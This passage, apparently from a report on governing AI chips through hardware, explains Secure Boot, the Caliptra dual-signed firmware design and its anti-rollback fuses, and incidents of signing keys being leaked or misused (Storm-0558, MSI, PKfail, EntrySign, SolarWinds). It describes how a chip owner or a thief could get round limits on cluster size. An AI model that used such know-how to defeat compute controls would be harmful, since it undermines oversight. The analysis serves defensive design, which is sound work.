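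Secure Boot, a feature of the UEFI standard for the firmware that starts a PC, reached most new PCs with Windows 8 in 2012. Unlike the TPM, it refuses software without an accepted signature, so it can control which operating system a PC may start. Most PCs trust Microsoft's keys by default, and the industry has been replacing the original certificates in 2026. For Windows 8, Microsoft required makers of PCs with Intel-compatible processors to let a physically present user switch Secure Boot off or install other keys. It forbade makers of Windows devices with ARM processors from allowing either. In 2015 it let makers of Windows 10 PCs choose whether to include the off switch.

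An owner who installs their own keys can reject everything Microsoft signs, although that may disable a graphics card whose start-up firmware carries only a Microsoft signature. Most owners never change the keys. Many versions of Linux start through a small program that Microsoft has signed, which then accepts keys chosen by the owner. In Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012), Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, used "lockdown" for devices that arrive with a fixed set of trusted keys and "certainty" for devices whose owners choose the keys.

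Makers of phones and games consoles mostly chose lockdown. iPhones start only operating systems signed by Apple. Sony sold the PlayStation 3 with an option to install Linux, then removed it in a 2010 firmware update. Owners who declined the update kept Linux but lost access to Sony's online service, much as Stallman had predicted for products whose rules change after the sale.

Some Android phones, including Google's Pixels, let owners install another operating system and the key that verifies it. GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android, uses this option. Stallman reports that some banking apps won't run on it because they rely on a Google service that checks for an official version of Android. Choosing the keys lets these owners control what the phone runs, but a bank can still use attestation to keep them from using its app, which is the problem Owner Override was meant to solve.

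The free software movement responded through copyright, with version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), published in 2007. If the maker of a consumer device sold with GPLv3 software can install modified versions, it must give buyers whatever they need to do the same, including any signing keys. The drafters had in mind TiVo's video recorders, which ran Linux but rejected versions that TiVo had not signed. The clause doesn't apply if nobody can change the software, for example because it sits in read-only memory. The maker may also deny network access to a modified device that harms the network. The clause had limited reach because Linux itself stayed on version 2.

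### A data-centre chip with an owner to restrain

An AI chip would enforce a limit on cluster size because its owner might otherwise exceed it, and Owner Override would make that enforcement useless. If the limit were 64 chips, an operator could link 10,000 and have every chip report a compliant configuration. Requiring physical presence would not prevent this, because the operator's staff work in the building. A chip that must report accurately on its owner also needs stronger physical protection than the TPM had, so some proposals add a tamper-proof processor.

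Several of the objections from 2002 are weaker for data-centre AI chips. The owner is usually a company, so the worry about a household's private files mostly does not apply, and GPLv3's clause on keys does not cover equipment sold only for business use. Customers who rent GPUs in confidential computing mode rely on attestation to check the cloud company, a use that Schoen regarded as speculative. An override would let that company falsify the report. Schoen's proposal for reports that only named organisations can check would suit an inspectorate, which needs to verify certain chips but does not need Nvidia's business partners to be able to.

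Anderson's objection to concentrated control is stronger for AI chips than it was for PCs, because most AI developers depend on one company's chips and have less freedom to buy elsewhere. His button that turns off another country's computers was an exaggeration in 2003, but a fail-closed licence would provide something close to it. Stallman's warning about changing terms still applies, since a policy signer could tighten the limit after a company had spent billions of dollars on chips. If a regulator accepted only firmware it had evaluated, a small operator with an unusual system could wait a long time for approval, for the reason Schoen gave.

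Requiring the owner's signature as well as the maker's on new firmware, as the Caliptra design allows, could give the owner some protection without the power to falsify reports. The owner could then block a hidden shutdown function, but could also block a legitimate tightening of the limit, so the rule-makers would have to decide in advance which changes need the owner's consent.

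## Caliptra: firmware signed by both vendor and owner

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into data-centre processors. Its boot code can require signatures on new firmware from both the vendor (the chipmaker) and the owner (usually the company that runs the data centre). This lets the owner block the chipmaker's updates, which partly answers critics of trusted computing who argued that owners should hold keys.

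### Development and use

Caliptra began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open chip designs, now hosts the code and documentation. According to slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the founders AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia make up the technical committee, major decisions need three-quarters of the vote, and anyone may contribute to the design or build it into a chip. The specification reached version 1.0 in March 2024 and version 2.0 in July 2025. In October 2025 Microsoft introduced version 2.1, which Bryankel (2025) describes in *Caliptra 2.1* as a complete security subsystem with quantum-resilient cryptography.

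It is hard to tell which AI accelerators on sale in late 2026 contain Caliptra, because the specifications do not list products and the companies that founded the project are not obliged to use it. Nvidia's public documents on Hopper and Blackwell describe firmware that Nvidia alone signs. Even a chip that contains Caliptra may not enforce the owner's signature, because the chipmaker or the owner has to set this up first. There is little public evidence of how dual signing works in practice on AI chips.

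### The boot check

Caliptra's firmware arrives with a manifest that contains public keys, signatures, a version number and a hash of the code. The main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, sets out 12 checks that the chip's read-only boot code makes at start-up. In condensed form, the boot code does the following:

1. It hashes the list of vendor keys in the manifest and compares the result with a fingerprint in the chip's fuses. If they differ, the boot fails.
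2. It confirms that the vendor keys used for this release are on the list and that no fuse has revoked them.
3. It hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with a second fingerprint. If the fuses for this fingerprint are blank, it skips the comparison.
4. It checks the vendor's signatures and then the owner's.
5. It recomputes the hashes of the firmware, which the signatures cover indirectly.
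6. It compares the release's security version number with the anti-rollback counter and refuses a lower one.

The chip's fuses can store a single 384-bit hash of the list of vendor keys rather than every key, because changing any key on the list would change the hash. The owner's signature covers everything the vendor's does, plus a short field in which the owner can set dates for the chip's certificates. The owner can countersign a finished release without sending it back to the vendor.

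### Who sets each value

Fuses are permanent, so it matters who burns them and when.

| Value | When it becomes fixed | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of vendor keys | Manufacture | Chipmaker |
| Fingerprint of owner keys | Manufacture or after delivery | Chipmaker or owner, depending on the design |
| Revocation bits | After delivery | Whoever the chipmaker's design authorises |
| Anti-rollback counter | After delivery | Boot code, following a signed release |

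The main specification lets someone burn the owner's fingerprint after delivery, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* assigns this step to manufacture. The specification's fuse table is marked as needing an update, and the guide describes its contents as guidance rather than requirements.

Burning the fingerprint of the buyer's key into the chip at the factory requires the chipmaker to know that key in advance, which suits a cloud company ordering its own chips but not a GPU sold through distributors. Burning it later lets the buyer choose the key, but an intruder could claim the chip by burning in the fingerprint of their own key first. The specification requires chipmakers to control access to these fuses but lets them decide how. The boot check doesn't confirm that the "owner" bought the chip, so a leasing company or a government could hold that key.

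If the owner's fuses are blank, the boot code takes the owner's public key from the manifest and keeps it until the chip loses power. The owner's signature then gives no protection against a thief with the vendor's signing key, who could put their own owner key in the manifest. But the chip includes the owner key in its attestation, so an inspector who knew the right key would notice the substitution. Hot Chips (2023), a set of conference slides on Caliptra, calls this arrangement "stateless Owner Authorization".

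CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* also describes a way to change owners, using an ownership record stored outside the fuses. Once the record is locked, the chip uses the key specified in it instead of the fingerprint in the fuses. If a locked record is missing or damaged and the recovery procedure fails, the chip does not start. When an owner relies on the fuses alone, there is no standard way to replace the owner's key, so the chipmaker has to devise one.

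### What the owner can and cannot block

Once the chip is configured to require a particular owner's signature, that owner can reject a release even if a court ordered the vendor to sign it. A thief who copies the vendor's signing key still needs the owner's key to load firmware on the chip.

The veto is only useful if the owner can tell a good release from a bad one. Caliptra's code is public, and the project aims for repeatable builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The owner can rebuild the release and compare hashes before signing. Much of the other firmware on a commercial chip is proprietary, and an owner who cannot read it has to sign it largely on trust.

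The owner cannot install firmware that the vendor has not signed, so an owner key alone would not help the Nouveau developers or a government with its own audited version. Nor can the owner make the vendor repair a flaw. The owner can refuse later updates, but this does not remove a licence check already in the installed firmware, and the chip may still stop when its licence runs out.

How much firmware the veto covers depends on how the chipmaker uses Caliptra. In what the specification calls passive mode, Caliptra authenticates its own firmware and records hashes of the rest, while other boot code decides whether that other firmware may run. The owner's signature on Caliptra's firmware would then not block a change to the GPU's main firmware, although attestation could reveal the change. In subsystem mode, Caliptra also authenticates a manifest for the rest of the chip, and the other components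 start only after it approves them. A buyer who wants a veto over the main firmware needs subsystem mode or an equivalent check in the chipmaker's own boot code.

Caliptra also gives the owner some protection against forged attestations. Each chip derives its factory identity from a secret stored at manufacture, which someone may have copied before delivery. The owner can have the chip mix fresh random data into a new identity, then register it and stop relying on the old one. A thief who has only the factory secret cannot derive the new identity. The specification provides two slots for this data, so a second-hand buyer may find both already used. The owner has to be careful when first registering the chip, because a thief could still pass off another machine as the real one at that point.

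### Retiring a vendor key

The vendor's fingerprint covers up to four conventional (elliptic-curve) public keys and a set of post-quantum keys. The boot-code specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* gives each key one revocation bit. Burning bit *n* permanently disables key *n*, and the chip then rejects any release that relies on it, including those the vendor signed before the key was stolen.

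The vendor has to re-sign the current release with the next key, get the owner's signature, and have operators install it before anyone burns the old key's bit. If they burn the bit first, the chip will reject its stored firmware the next time it powers up. Caliptra can install some updates without a full restart, but switching vendor keys requires a cold boot of every affected chip. A data centre in the middle of a long training run would have to stop work. Each chip continues to accept the stolen key until it burns that key's bit.

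The vendor has four elliptic-curve keys and can safely retire three. Under the published rule, every release needs an elliptic-curve signature whichever post-quantum method it uses, so a chip with all four keys disabled would accept no firmware. If the last key leaks, the vendor has to either leave it valid or disable the chip. PC makers faced a similar choice when keys with fingerprints fixed in fuses leaked. Dual signing makes this less serious, since the thief would still need the owner's signature.

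A chipmaker that replaces its key every January as a precaution will be using its last one by the fourth year, with no spare if that key is stolen. If it never replaces a key, it keeps all its spares, but a thief nobody has noticed can go on signing firmware for as long as the chips are in use. One reasonable compromise is to schedule few replacements and reserve at least one key for emergencies, storing its private half in a separate place.

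A chipmaker can also provide for more vendor keys at the factory. The reference fuse table in the *Provisioning Guide* has 16 slots for vendor fingerprints, each with its own revocation bits. If each slot covered four different elliptic-curve keys, the chip could hold 64 of them. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* notes that schemes of this kind are limited by the number of keys provisioned in advance. The security of the extra slots also depends on the code that can access them. CHIPS Alliance warns that in the current version the firmware running after start-up could undo the lock on these fingerprints.

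### Post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out an elliptic-curve signing key from its public half. No such computer is known to exist, but nobody can replace the boot code in a chip's read-only memory after manufacture, so the designers have to prepare for one now. In Caliptra 2.x, the vendor and the owner each sign every release twice, once with the elliptic-curve method ECDSA and once with a post-quantum method, and the boot code requires all four signatures. An attacker would have to defeat both methods. Version 1.0 had a fuse that turned on the post-quantum check.

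Chipmakers can choose between two post-quantum methods, which place different demands on whoever holds the key.

LMS builds its signatures out of hashes. A Caliptra LMS key contains 2¹⁵, or 32,768, one-time keys, and each signature uses up one. That is ample for firmware releases, but the signer must never reuse a one-time key, because reuse can let an attacker forge a signature. Restoring an HSM from an old backup is therefore dangerous, since the backup may not show which keys have been used. The vendor's list has room for 32 LMS keys, and the specification recommends creating them in several HSMs in different places, so each site keeps its own count of used keys.

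ML-DSA relies on a lattice problem and does not require the signer to keep count of signatures, so backups are simpler. Its signatures take up 4,627 bytes, compared with 1,620 for LMS and 96 for ECDSA, a modest increase for a firmware file. The vendor gets only four ML-DSA keys, but it is already limited to four elliptic-curve keys.

Requiring two signature methods does little against a dishonest insider if the same people approve both signatures. A vendor could give the two signing keys to different teams, which would make the boot check a crude two-of-two rule within the company, but the specification doesn't call for this.

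### How long the anti-rollback fuses last

An ordinary binary counter needs to clear bits as it counts (going from 3 to 4 changes 011 to 100), which fuses cannot do, so Caliptra counts by the number of bits it has burned. With *N* usable bits and *r* security releases a year that each burn one, the counter lasts:

years = *N* / *r*

The main specification requires a counter of at least 64 steps and gives Caliptra's own firmware 128 bits. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* also describes optional counters for other parts of the chip, and its sample configuration gives each one eight steps. The document recommends storing each step in three fuses so one failed bit does not lower the count.

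| Usable bits | Four releases a year | Twelve releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 years | 8 months |
| 64 | 16 years | 5 years 4 months |
| 128 | 32 years | 10 years 8 months |

Large cloud companies commonly write off servers over about five or six years. The main counter would last longer than that at four releases a year, and even monthly increases would use only 72 of its 128 bits in six years. A counter with only eight steps would run out before the servers were written off. Once a counter is full, the chip still rejects versions below the maximum but can no longer tell later releases apart, so an owner could replace a new release with any other that carries the maximum number.

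Several releases can share one security version number, which is separate from the ordinary release number, so a chipmaker does not have to burn a bit for every release. If the chip has the optional component counters, a release can have a security version of 10 but set the minimum accepted version to 7. An operator can then return to version 8 if version 10 crashes, and raise the minimum later.

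Raising the minimum version too quickly prevents a return to earlier firmware. If someone mistakenly labelled a release 100 instead of 10, Caliptra would burn the main counter up to 100. Every later release would have to carry at least that number, and the remaining 28 steps would last seven years at four steps a year. The owner's signature also covers the version number, which gives a second organisation a chance to spot the mistake.

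Raising the minimum firmware version too rarely leaves chips exposed to old flaws. If a vendor fixes a serious hole in January but does not raise the minimum until December, anyone who controls where the chip gets its firmware can reinstall the flawed version during those 11 months. A regulator would want the minimum to rise as soon as a new limit on cluster size took effect, but a data-centre operator would prefer to test the release for a few weeks first.

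A fuse can also switch anti-rollback off altogether. The main specification permits this when a separate component handles rollback, but the anti-rollback specification says that nobody should burn the fuse on production devices. An inspector could find out whether it had been burned, because the chip measures the fuse's state and attests to it. The chip also keeps a record of each firmware version it has run since it last powered up, which would reveal that it briefly ran a flawed version even if it has since moved to a sound one. A full power cycle clears that record, so the inspector would have to request it before the owner did one.

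These protections assume that the owner doesn't open the chip. Caliptra's threat model covers attacks such as disturbing the power supply but excludes those that remove the packaging or the chip's layers. As with the TPM, that boundary suits a company protecting its own servers better than a regulator trying to restrain the owner.

### EntrySign: a bad check and no stolen key

In early 2025 Google security researchers disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in several generations of AMD processors, including server chips. After sale, AMD can still change a processor's microcode, the low-level instructions that determine how the processor carries out some operations. The processors are supposed to accept only changes that AMD has signed. But the check used an unsuitable method to compute an update's fingerprint, and the researchers were able to produce their own microcode that the processors accepted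 as AMD's.

The researchers did not need AMD's signing key, so it made no difference how AMD stored the key or how many people had to approve a signature. An attacker needed administrator-level control of the computer, which made the flaw less useful for breaking in from outside. It was more serious for confidential computing, where the cloud company has that control. AMD issued updates that corrected the check, and computer makers had to distribute them to their customers.

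An owner's signature would not have helped AMD if both checks had used the same faulty fingerprint. Caliptra's two signature methods give it some independence, but a single chain of SHA-384 hashes links the signed header to the firmware. An error in how the boot code computed or compared those hashes could therefore defeat both the vendor's and the owner's checks. At start-up, Caliptra tests its cryptography against known answers. This would catch a broken circuit, but not a correct implementation of the wrong method, which was AMD's problem.

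Publishing the code is a better defence against that kind of mistake, because outsiders can examine the method before chips go into production. They still have to trust that the chipmaker built what the project published. If they find an error in Caliptra's boot code afterwards, an update cannot fix it because the code is in read-only memory. The chipmaker would have to work around the error elsewhere in the system or correct it in the next version of the chip.

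## Stolen and leaked signing keys: Microsoft, MSI and PKfail

Unlike EntrySign, three cases that came to light in 2023 and 2024 involved signing keys that reached unauthorised people. The possible harm depended mostly on how many machines accepted the key and how quickly its rightful holder could make them reject it.

### Microsoft's consumer key

When someone signs in to an online mailbox, the provider issues a token, a short signed message that identifies the user. The mail service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. Like an operating licence for a chip, a token is a signed, time-limited permission that anyone with the signing key can create.

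In May and June 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, forged tokens with a key that Microsoft created in 2016. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private-sector experts. The Board found that the group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

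Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Its newer system for business accounts rotated keys automatically, but staff still rotated consumer keys by hand, and not often. After a major cloud outage linked to this manual process in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had not yet built the automatic replacement, and no alarm warned anyone that an old key was still active. Stopping was an understandable response to an outage that had hurt customers, when the old key had not yet caused any harm, but it left a seven-year-old key still working in 2023.

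Microsoft used separate keys for consumer and business accounts, so even a valid consumer key should not have opened a government mailbox. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up a single address where their software could fetch the current public keys for both, but it did not adequately update the code libraries that check tokens to tell the two sets apart. Exchange Online, its business mail service, therefore accepted signatures from either set, and the stolen key could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

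The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its analysts had written an alert for unusual access to mailboxes, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. It had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and told Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into devices. It took ten days to discover that the tokens were signed with a key that should no longer have been in use.

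Revocation took effect quickly because the software that checks tokens runs on Microsoft's own servers. Microsoft invalidated the key and cleared stored credentials derived from it, and the group almost immediately went back to phishing for passwords. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed with the key, so any signature made with it had to be a forgery, and staff could find the group's targets by searching their logs for it.

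Microsoft has never established how or when the group got the key. Its 46 hypotheses included that an insider copied the key when it was created and that an adversary used a quantum computer. In September 2023 it published a likely explanation, that a system crash in 2021 had left the key in a diagnostic file, which staff moved to the corporate network, where the group had taken over an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the public account until March 2024. The group had broken into the corporate network in 2021, through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought, but Microsoft has no direct evidence that connects the two intrusions. It also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. The Board considered an unexplained theft far more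 serious than an explained one, because the victim can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness that allowed it.

Microsoft has since rebuilt much of the system. *Securing our future* (Microsoft, 2025) reports that by September 2024 the company had moved the keys that sign consumer and business tokens to HSMs with automatic rotation. It then moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines. Microsoft later reported that it had also moved about 95% of the business signing service, and that standard libraries now check more than 94% of the business tokens used within the company. These checks address the flaw that let a consumer key open business mailboxes.

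Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that 98.7% of credentials are isolated so that an intruder can't use them to move between environments, and sets a 2029 target for post-quantum cryptography in critical products. It gives no separate figure for signing keys. All these numbers are the company's own. Because the theft remains unexplained, Microsoft could tell The Hacker News only that the changes help against methods "that we suspect the actor used" (*Microsoft Secures MSA Signing*, 2025).

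### MSI's firmware keys

MSI, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and motherboards, had a harder problem, because the checks that trusted its keys ran inside machines it had already sold. In spring 2023 an extortion group called Money Message claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of MSI's data and demanded $4 million, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. The group then started publishing the data.

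In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025), working for the firmware security company Binarly, counted the keys in the published archive. They found 27 keys that MSI used to sign firmware images for 57 products, four Boot Guard keys for 116 products, and an Intel-related key that affected 14 devices from several makers.

MSI uses an image-signing key to show that an update came from MSI. Intel's Boot Guard checks the first part of the firmware each time the machine starts. Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak* explains why losing both the image-signing key and the Boot Guard key is worse than losing one. If only the image-signing key had leaked, a thief could have passed off a malicious update as MSI's, but Boot Guard should still have stopped the altered firmware from starting. On a product for which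 both keys leaked, the same firmware could pass both checks.

Boot Guard compares the computer maker's public key with a fingerprint in the machine's fuses. Intel designed this check but did not hold the keys. It told ServeTheHome that system manufacturers generate them and that "these are not Intel signing keys" (*Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked*, 2023). Intel therefore could not revoke them for MSI, whereas Microsoft had been able to block Nvidia's leaked certificates in Windows.

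Boot Guard uses two levels of signing keys. The fingerprint fused into each machine belongs to an upper key, which signs a manifest that names a lower key. The maker uses the lower key to approve each firmware release and can replace it if it leaks. But Binarly (2023) lists keys of both levels among the published files, and no software update can change the upper key's fingerprint after a machine leaves the factory.

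MSI could replace the image-signing keys by releasing firmware that trusts new ones, but machines that never get the update will still accept the old keys. For the Boot Guard keys, the only full remedy was new hardware. According to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, MSI also advised customers to get firmware only from its official website. That protects them from a doctored download, but not from an intruder who already controls the PC and can install firmware directly.

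MSI also has to keep signing genuine firmware for the affected machines with the leaked key, which anyone can download, because the machines accept no other Boot Guard key. Security experts told Dark Reading that the effects would last for years (*Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*). Matrosov and Pagani found that some firmware released in 2025 still depended on leaked Boot Guard keys.

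MSI had divided its products among its keys, with about two products for each image key and 29 for each Boot Guard key. The thieves took all 31 keys at once, so dividing the products this way did little to limit the damage.

Other firmware makers have lost Boot Guard keys without any extortion. In October 2022 someone published firmware data that included five keys, affecting 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. Early in 2025 two more keys turned up, partly unencrypted, in a firmware update package for Clevo computers. Binarly then found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that relied on the same two keys. Gigabyte buyers would have had no reason to suspect that their machines' security depended on Clevo.

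### PKfail: a test key in finished products

PKfail required no break-in at the PC makers it affected. Secure Boot on a PC relies on a Platform Key, which controls the lists of software that may start. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) calls it the "master key". Most PC makers buy their basic firmware from a few suppliers, and one of them, AMI, included a sample Platform Key for testing, with the words "DO NOT TRUST" in its certificate. Each PC maker was supposed to replace the sample with its own key, but many didn't.

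According to Schneier's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process*, someone who worked for several US device makers published the private half of one of these keys on GitHub in December 2022. More than 200 models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro trusted it. Binarly found another 21 keys whose names included "DO NOT SHIP" or "DO NOT TRUST". Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) gives a total of 813 products that shipped with test keys.

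Most of these keys have not appeared in public. But AMI had given them to customers and prospective customers for testing, so a PC maker that used one could not know how many other companies had a copy. For security, it had to treat the key as leaked.

Binarly found an untrusted Platform Key in more than 10% of its collection of tens of thousands of firmware images. The oldest dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024, according to Candid.Technology. Users then uploaded 10,095 different images to Binarly's free online checking tool, and 791 of them (7.8%) contained a test key, according to Binarly (2024). Binarly's figure of 8.5% comes from dividing by the safe images alone. People chose what to upload, so neither share is a reliable estimate for the PCs in use, but the two are fairly close. The affected equipment included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

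PKfail was easier to repair than the MSI leak because a PC stores its Platform Key in rewritable memory. The maker can replace the key with a firmware update, and on many PCs the owner can install a different one. Matrosov and Pagani had found no newly released devices with the problem by May 2025. Affected older machines remain exposed until someone replaces the key.

For 12 years, PC makers shipped a key with "DO NOT TRUST" in its name. An automatic search of each release for those words would have caught it. Matrosov and Pagani found a test key with a similar label on some Supermicro servers, in the firmware of the remote-management controller. Supermicro replied that it protected this key about as well as a production key. The researchers disagreed, and some months later they found that parts of the latest firmware still carried the test key's signature.

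### Limiting what one key can open

A rough measure of the damage from a stolen key is:

exposure = number of devices that accept the key × time until they stop accepting it

Microsoft's stolen key had enormous reach but remained usable for only a short time after discovery. Each of MSI's Boot Guard keys covered a few dozen products, but remains usable for the rest of the hardware's life. A chipmaker that keeps its root key offline can limit both the reach of a stolen subordinate key and the time it stays usable by restricting in advance the subordinate keys that the root authorises.

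The root signs a certificate for each subordinate key. The certificate contains that key's public half and the limits on its use, such as one chip model, one sales region, or one purpose (firmware, licences or policy updates). It also has a generation number *g*, which rises when the maker replaces the key. For each message, the chip would check:

accept = valid root signature on the certificate, **and** model, region and purpose all match, **and** *g* ≥ the chip's stored minimum, **and** valid signature on the message

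It is easy to leave out the check on which kind of key signed a message, since genuine messages pass without it. Microsoft had separate keys for separate purposes, but its mail service did not check which kind had signed a token. A chipmaker should therefore test that its chips reject a valid signature from the wrong key.

Dividing a million chips among several keys doesn't reduce the expected loss if each key is as easy to steal as a single one would be. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the expected loss with one key is 1% of a million, or 10,000 chips a year. With five keys covering 200,000 chips each, it is 5 × 1% × 200,000, also 10,000. The chance of losing at least one key rises to about 4.9%, but a single theft affects at most 200,000 chips, and the maker can deal with it while the other 800,000 run normally. This limit holds only if a thief who gets one key doesn't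 get the others too, a condition MSI failed to meet. Keys for different models or regions belong in different HSMs, under different administrators, if the maker can afford it.

Replacing keys more often reduces the second factor. If a key is retired after time *T* and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for *T*/2 on average and *T* at most. The Board recommended automatic rotation, perhaps monthly, for cloud providers' signing keys. Monthly rotation would have given Storm-0558 at most a month to use its stolen key, unless it could steal each new key too. The Board also recommended that providers log all access to signing keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires, so that they can investigate thefts they discover late.

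Providers can rotate keys monthly on their own servers, but the same method can't be applied directly to an AI chip. The chip needs a way to detect that a key has expired, and it may have no trustworthy clock, since its owner controls the server that supplies the date. One alternative is for the chip to count its operating hours, much as offline licensing counts work, and require a new certificate after a set number.

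### The roles in The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for distributing software updates safely even after some of the signing keys have been stolen. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. TUF divides signing among four roles.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys should be |
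|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys for every role, with the number of signatures each role needs | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each approved file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, at frequent intervals | Online |

The targets role can delegate part of its authority, for example by letting another team sign only one product's files. The snapshot role prevents an attacker from combining old and new files for different components in a mixture the maker never released. The timestamp role lets a device notice if someone is hiding updates from it. Each signed list has an expiry date, so a device that receives nothing new eventually detects a problem, though it can't force the update to arrive.

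Only the timestamp key must always be available to an automated process. A thief with only that key can present old information as current for longer, but can't approve a new file. To make devices install malicious software, the thief needs enough targets keys to meet the required number of signatures.

When the holders of TUF's root keys want to change them, they publish version *N* + 1 of the root list, signed by the required number of keys from version *N* and the required number from version *N* + 1. If the old list requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new list must carry at least two from the old keys and three from the new. A device that has been off for years downloads every intermediate version and checks each against the one before, so it can follow several key changes without anyone visiting it.

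The procedure fails if a thief obtains enough root keys to meet the threshold. In that case, the specification advises replacing the root keys by a separate route and assuming that attackers have already taken over the affected machines. It warns that safe recovery is "nearly impossible".

Uptane, a standard for updating the computers in vehicles, uses the same roles, so the approach can be used beyond ordinary software. TUF's checks need storage, the current date and a fair amount of code, which may be more than an AI chip's boot code can support. Running the checks on the server instead would protect the owner from outsiders, but it would not constrain an owner who controls the server.

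A thief with certain keys for The Update Framework (TUF) can publish a release with a very high version number, so that devices reject all later genuine releases as too old. To recover, the holders of TUF's root keys replace the stolen keys, which prompts devices to delete the stored version numbers. A chip that records its version count in fuses can't reset it, so it would be safer for the chip to limit how far a single release can raise the count.

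### A worked example with one million chips

Suppose a chipmaker has sold a million AI chips, 200,000 of each of five models, spread evenly over four regions. The root uses five keys, any three of which can authorise a change. It has certified one firmware key for each model and one licence key for each region. The chips' boot code enforces the limits in each certificate.

| The thief holds | Chips exposed | How the maker replaces the key |
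|---|---|---|
| Three of the five root keys | 1,000,000 | A spare root fixed in the fuses at the factory, or servicing by hand |
| Two of the five root keys | 0 | The other three holders sign a new root list |
| One region's licence key | 250,000 | The root certifies a new key with a higher generation number |
| One model's firmware key | 200,000 | The root certifies a new key, and the maker re-signs the firmware |

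With three root keys, the thief can certify new firmware and licence keys for every chip. The thief can also publish a new root list, and any chip that receives it before the maker's version will accept the thief's authority and reject the maker's. If the maker fixed a second root's fingerprint in the fuses and kept that root's keys elsewhere, it can switch chips to the spare and disable the old root, but only on chips the thief hasn't reached first. Technicians have to service the rest by hand, if the design allows such a repair at all. At half an hour per chip, a million chips would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for 250 people. If the maker had used a single root key, one theft would have been enough to cause this.

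A thief with a regional licence key can let 250,000 chips operate without the licensing authority's consent, but can't change the firmware or affect the other three regions. The root holders can certify a replacement key within days. Getting the chips to reject the old key is harder, because an owner who is buying forged licences has no reason to install an update that blocks them. Microsoft could revoke its own stolen key without the intruders' cooperation because it controlled the servers that checked the tokens.

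Expiry is therefore more dependable than revocation for licence keys. If each certificate lasts 90 days, which the chip counts as 2,160 operating hours, a thief who copies the key at a random moment gets 45 days of use on average from chips that run continuously. Across 250,000 chips, that is at worst about 11 million chip-days of unlicensed operation. With a five-year key and no effective revocation, the average is two and a half years, or about 228 million chip-days.

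Stealing the firmware key exposes the fewest chips but gives the thief more control over each one. The thief can sign firmware that has no licence check, for chips of that model in any region. As with a Caliptra vendor key, operators have to install the re-signed release before anyone burns the fuse that revokes the old key. Operators who fear an outside attacker will do this quickly, but an operator who wants to escape the limits will keep the thief's firmware, and an inspector would have to find those chips through attestation. The maker could reduce the damage by putting the licence check in a separate component with its own key, as long as the main firmware can't bypass that component.

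The maker could also issue a separate firmware key for each model in each region. One stolen key would then expose 50,000 chips, but the maker would have 20 firmware keys to protect instead of five. Among PC makers, Matrosov and Pagani found six different Platform Keys in Acer's firmware and 154 in Lenovo's. They note that fewer keys are easier to store and secure, but each leak then affects more devices. AI chip makers sell fewer models than PC makers, at much higher prices, so guarding 20 keys well seems affordable.

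All these replacement times run from when somebody notices the theft. Microsoft learned about its stolen key from a customer. The Board recommended that cloud providers record every token they issue and reject any not on record. A licensing authority could similarly number its licences and check the numbers that chips report against its own list. A number it had never issued would reveal a stolen key, as long as the chip using the forged licence was still reporting.

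## Valid signatures on malicious changes: SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Bybit

Attackers have also obtained valid signatures without stealing a key, by misleading the people who controlled it or by becoming one of them. This happened at the software company SolarWinds in 2020, in the open-source project XZ Utils in 2024 and at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025.

### SolarWinds' altered builds

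SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. Hackers whom the United States has linked to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds' systems in 2019 or earlier, according to SecurityWeek. In October 2019 they tested whether they could add code to an Orion release without being noticed. SolarWinds sent the altered release to its customers.

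CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a program on SolarWinds' build server that waited for Orion's compilation to begin and then swapped in one altered source file. The hackers never changed the source code repository, where a reviewer might have noticed. The program also had safeguards against build failures, which might have led developers to investigate. SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it through its normal update process (Krebs on Security, 2021).

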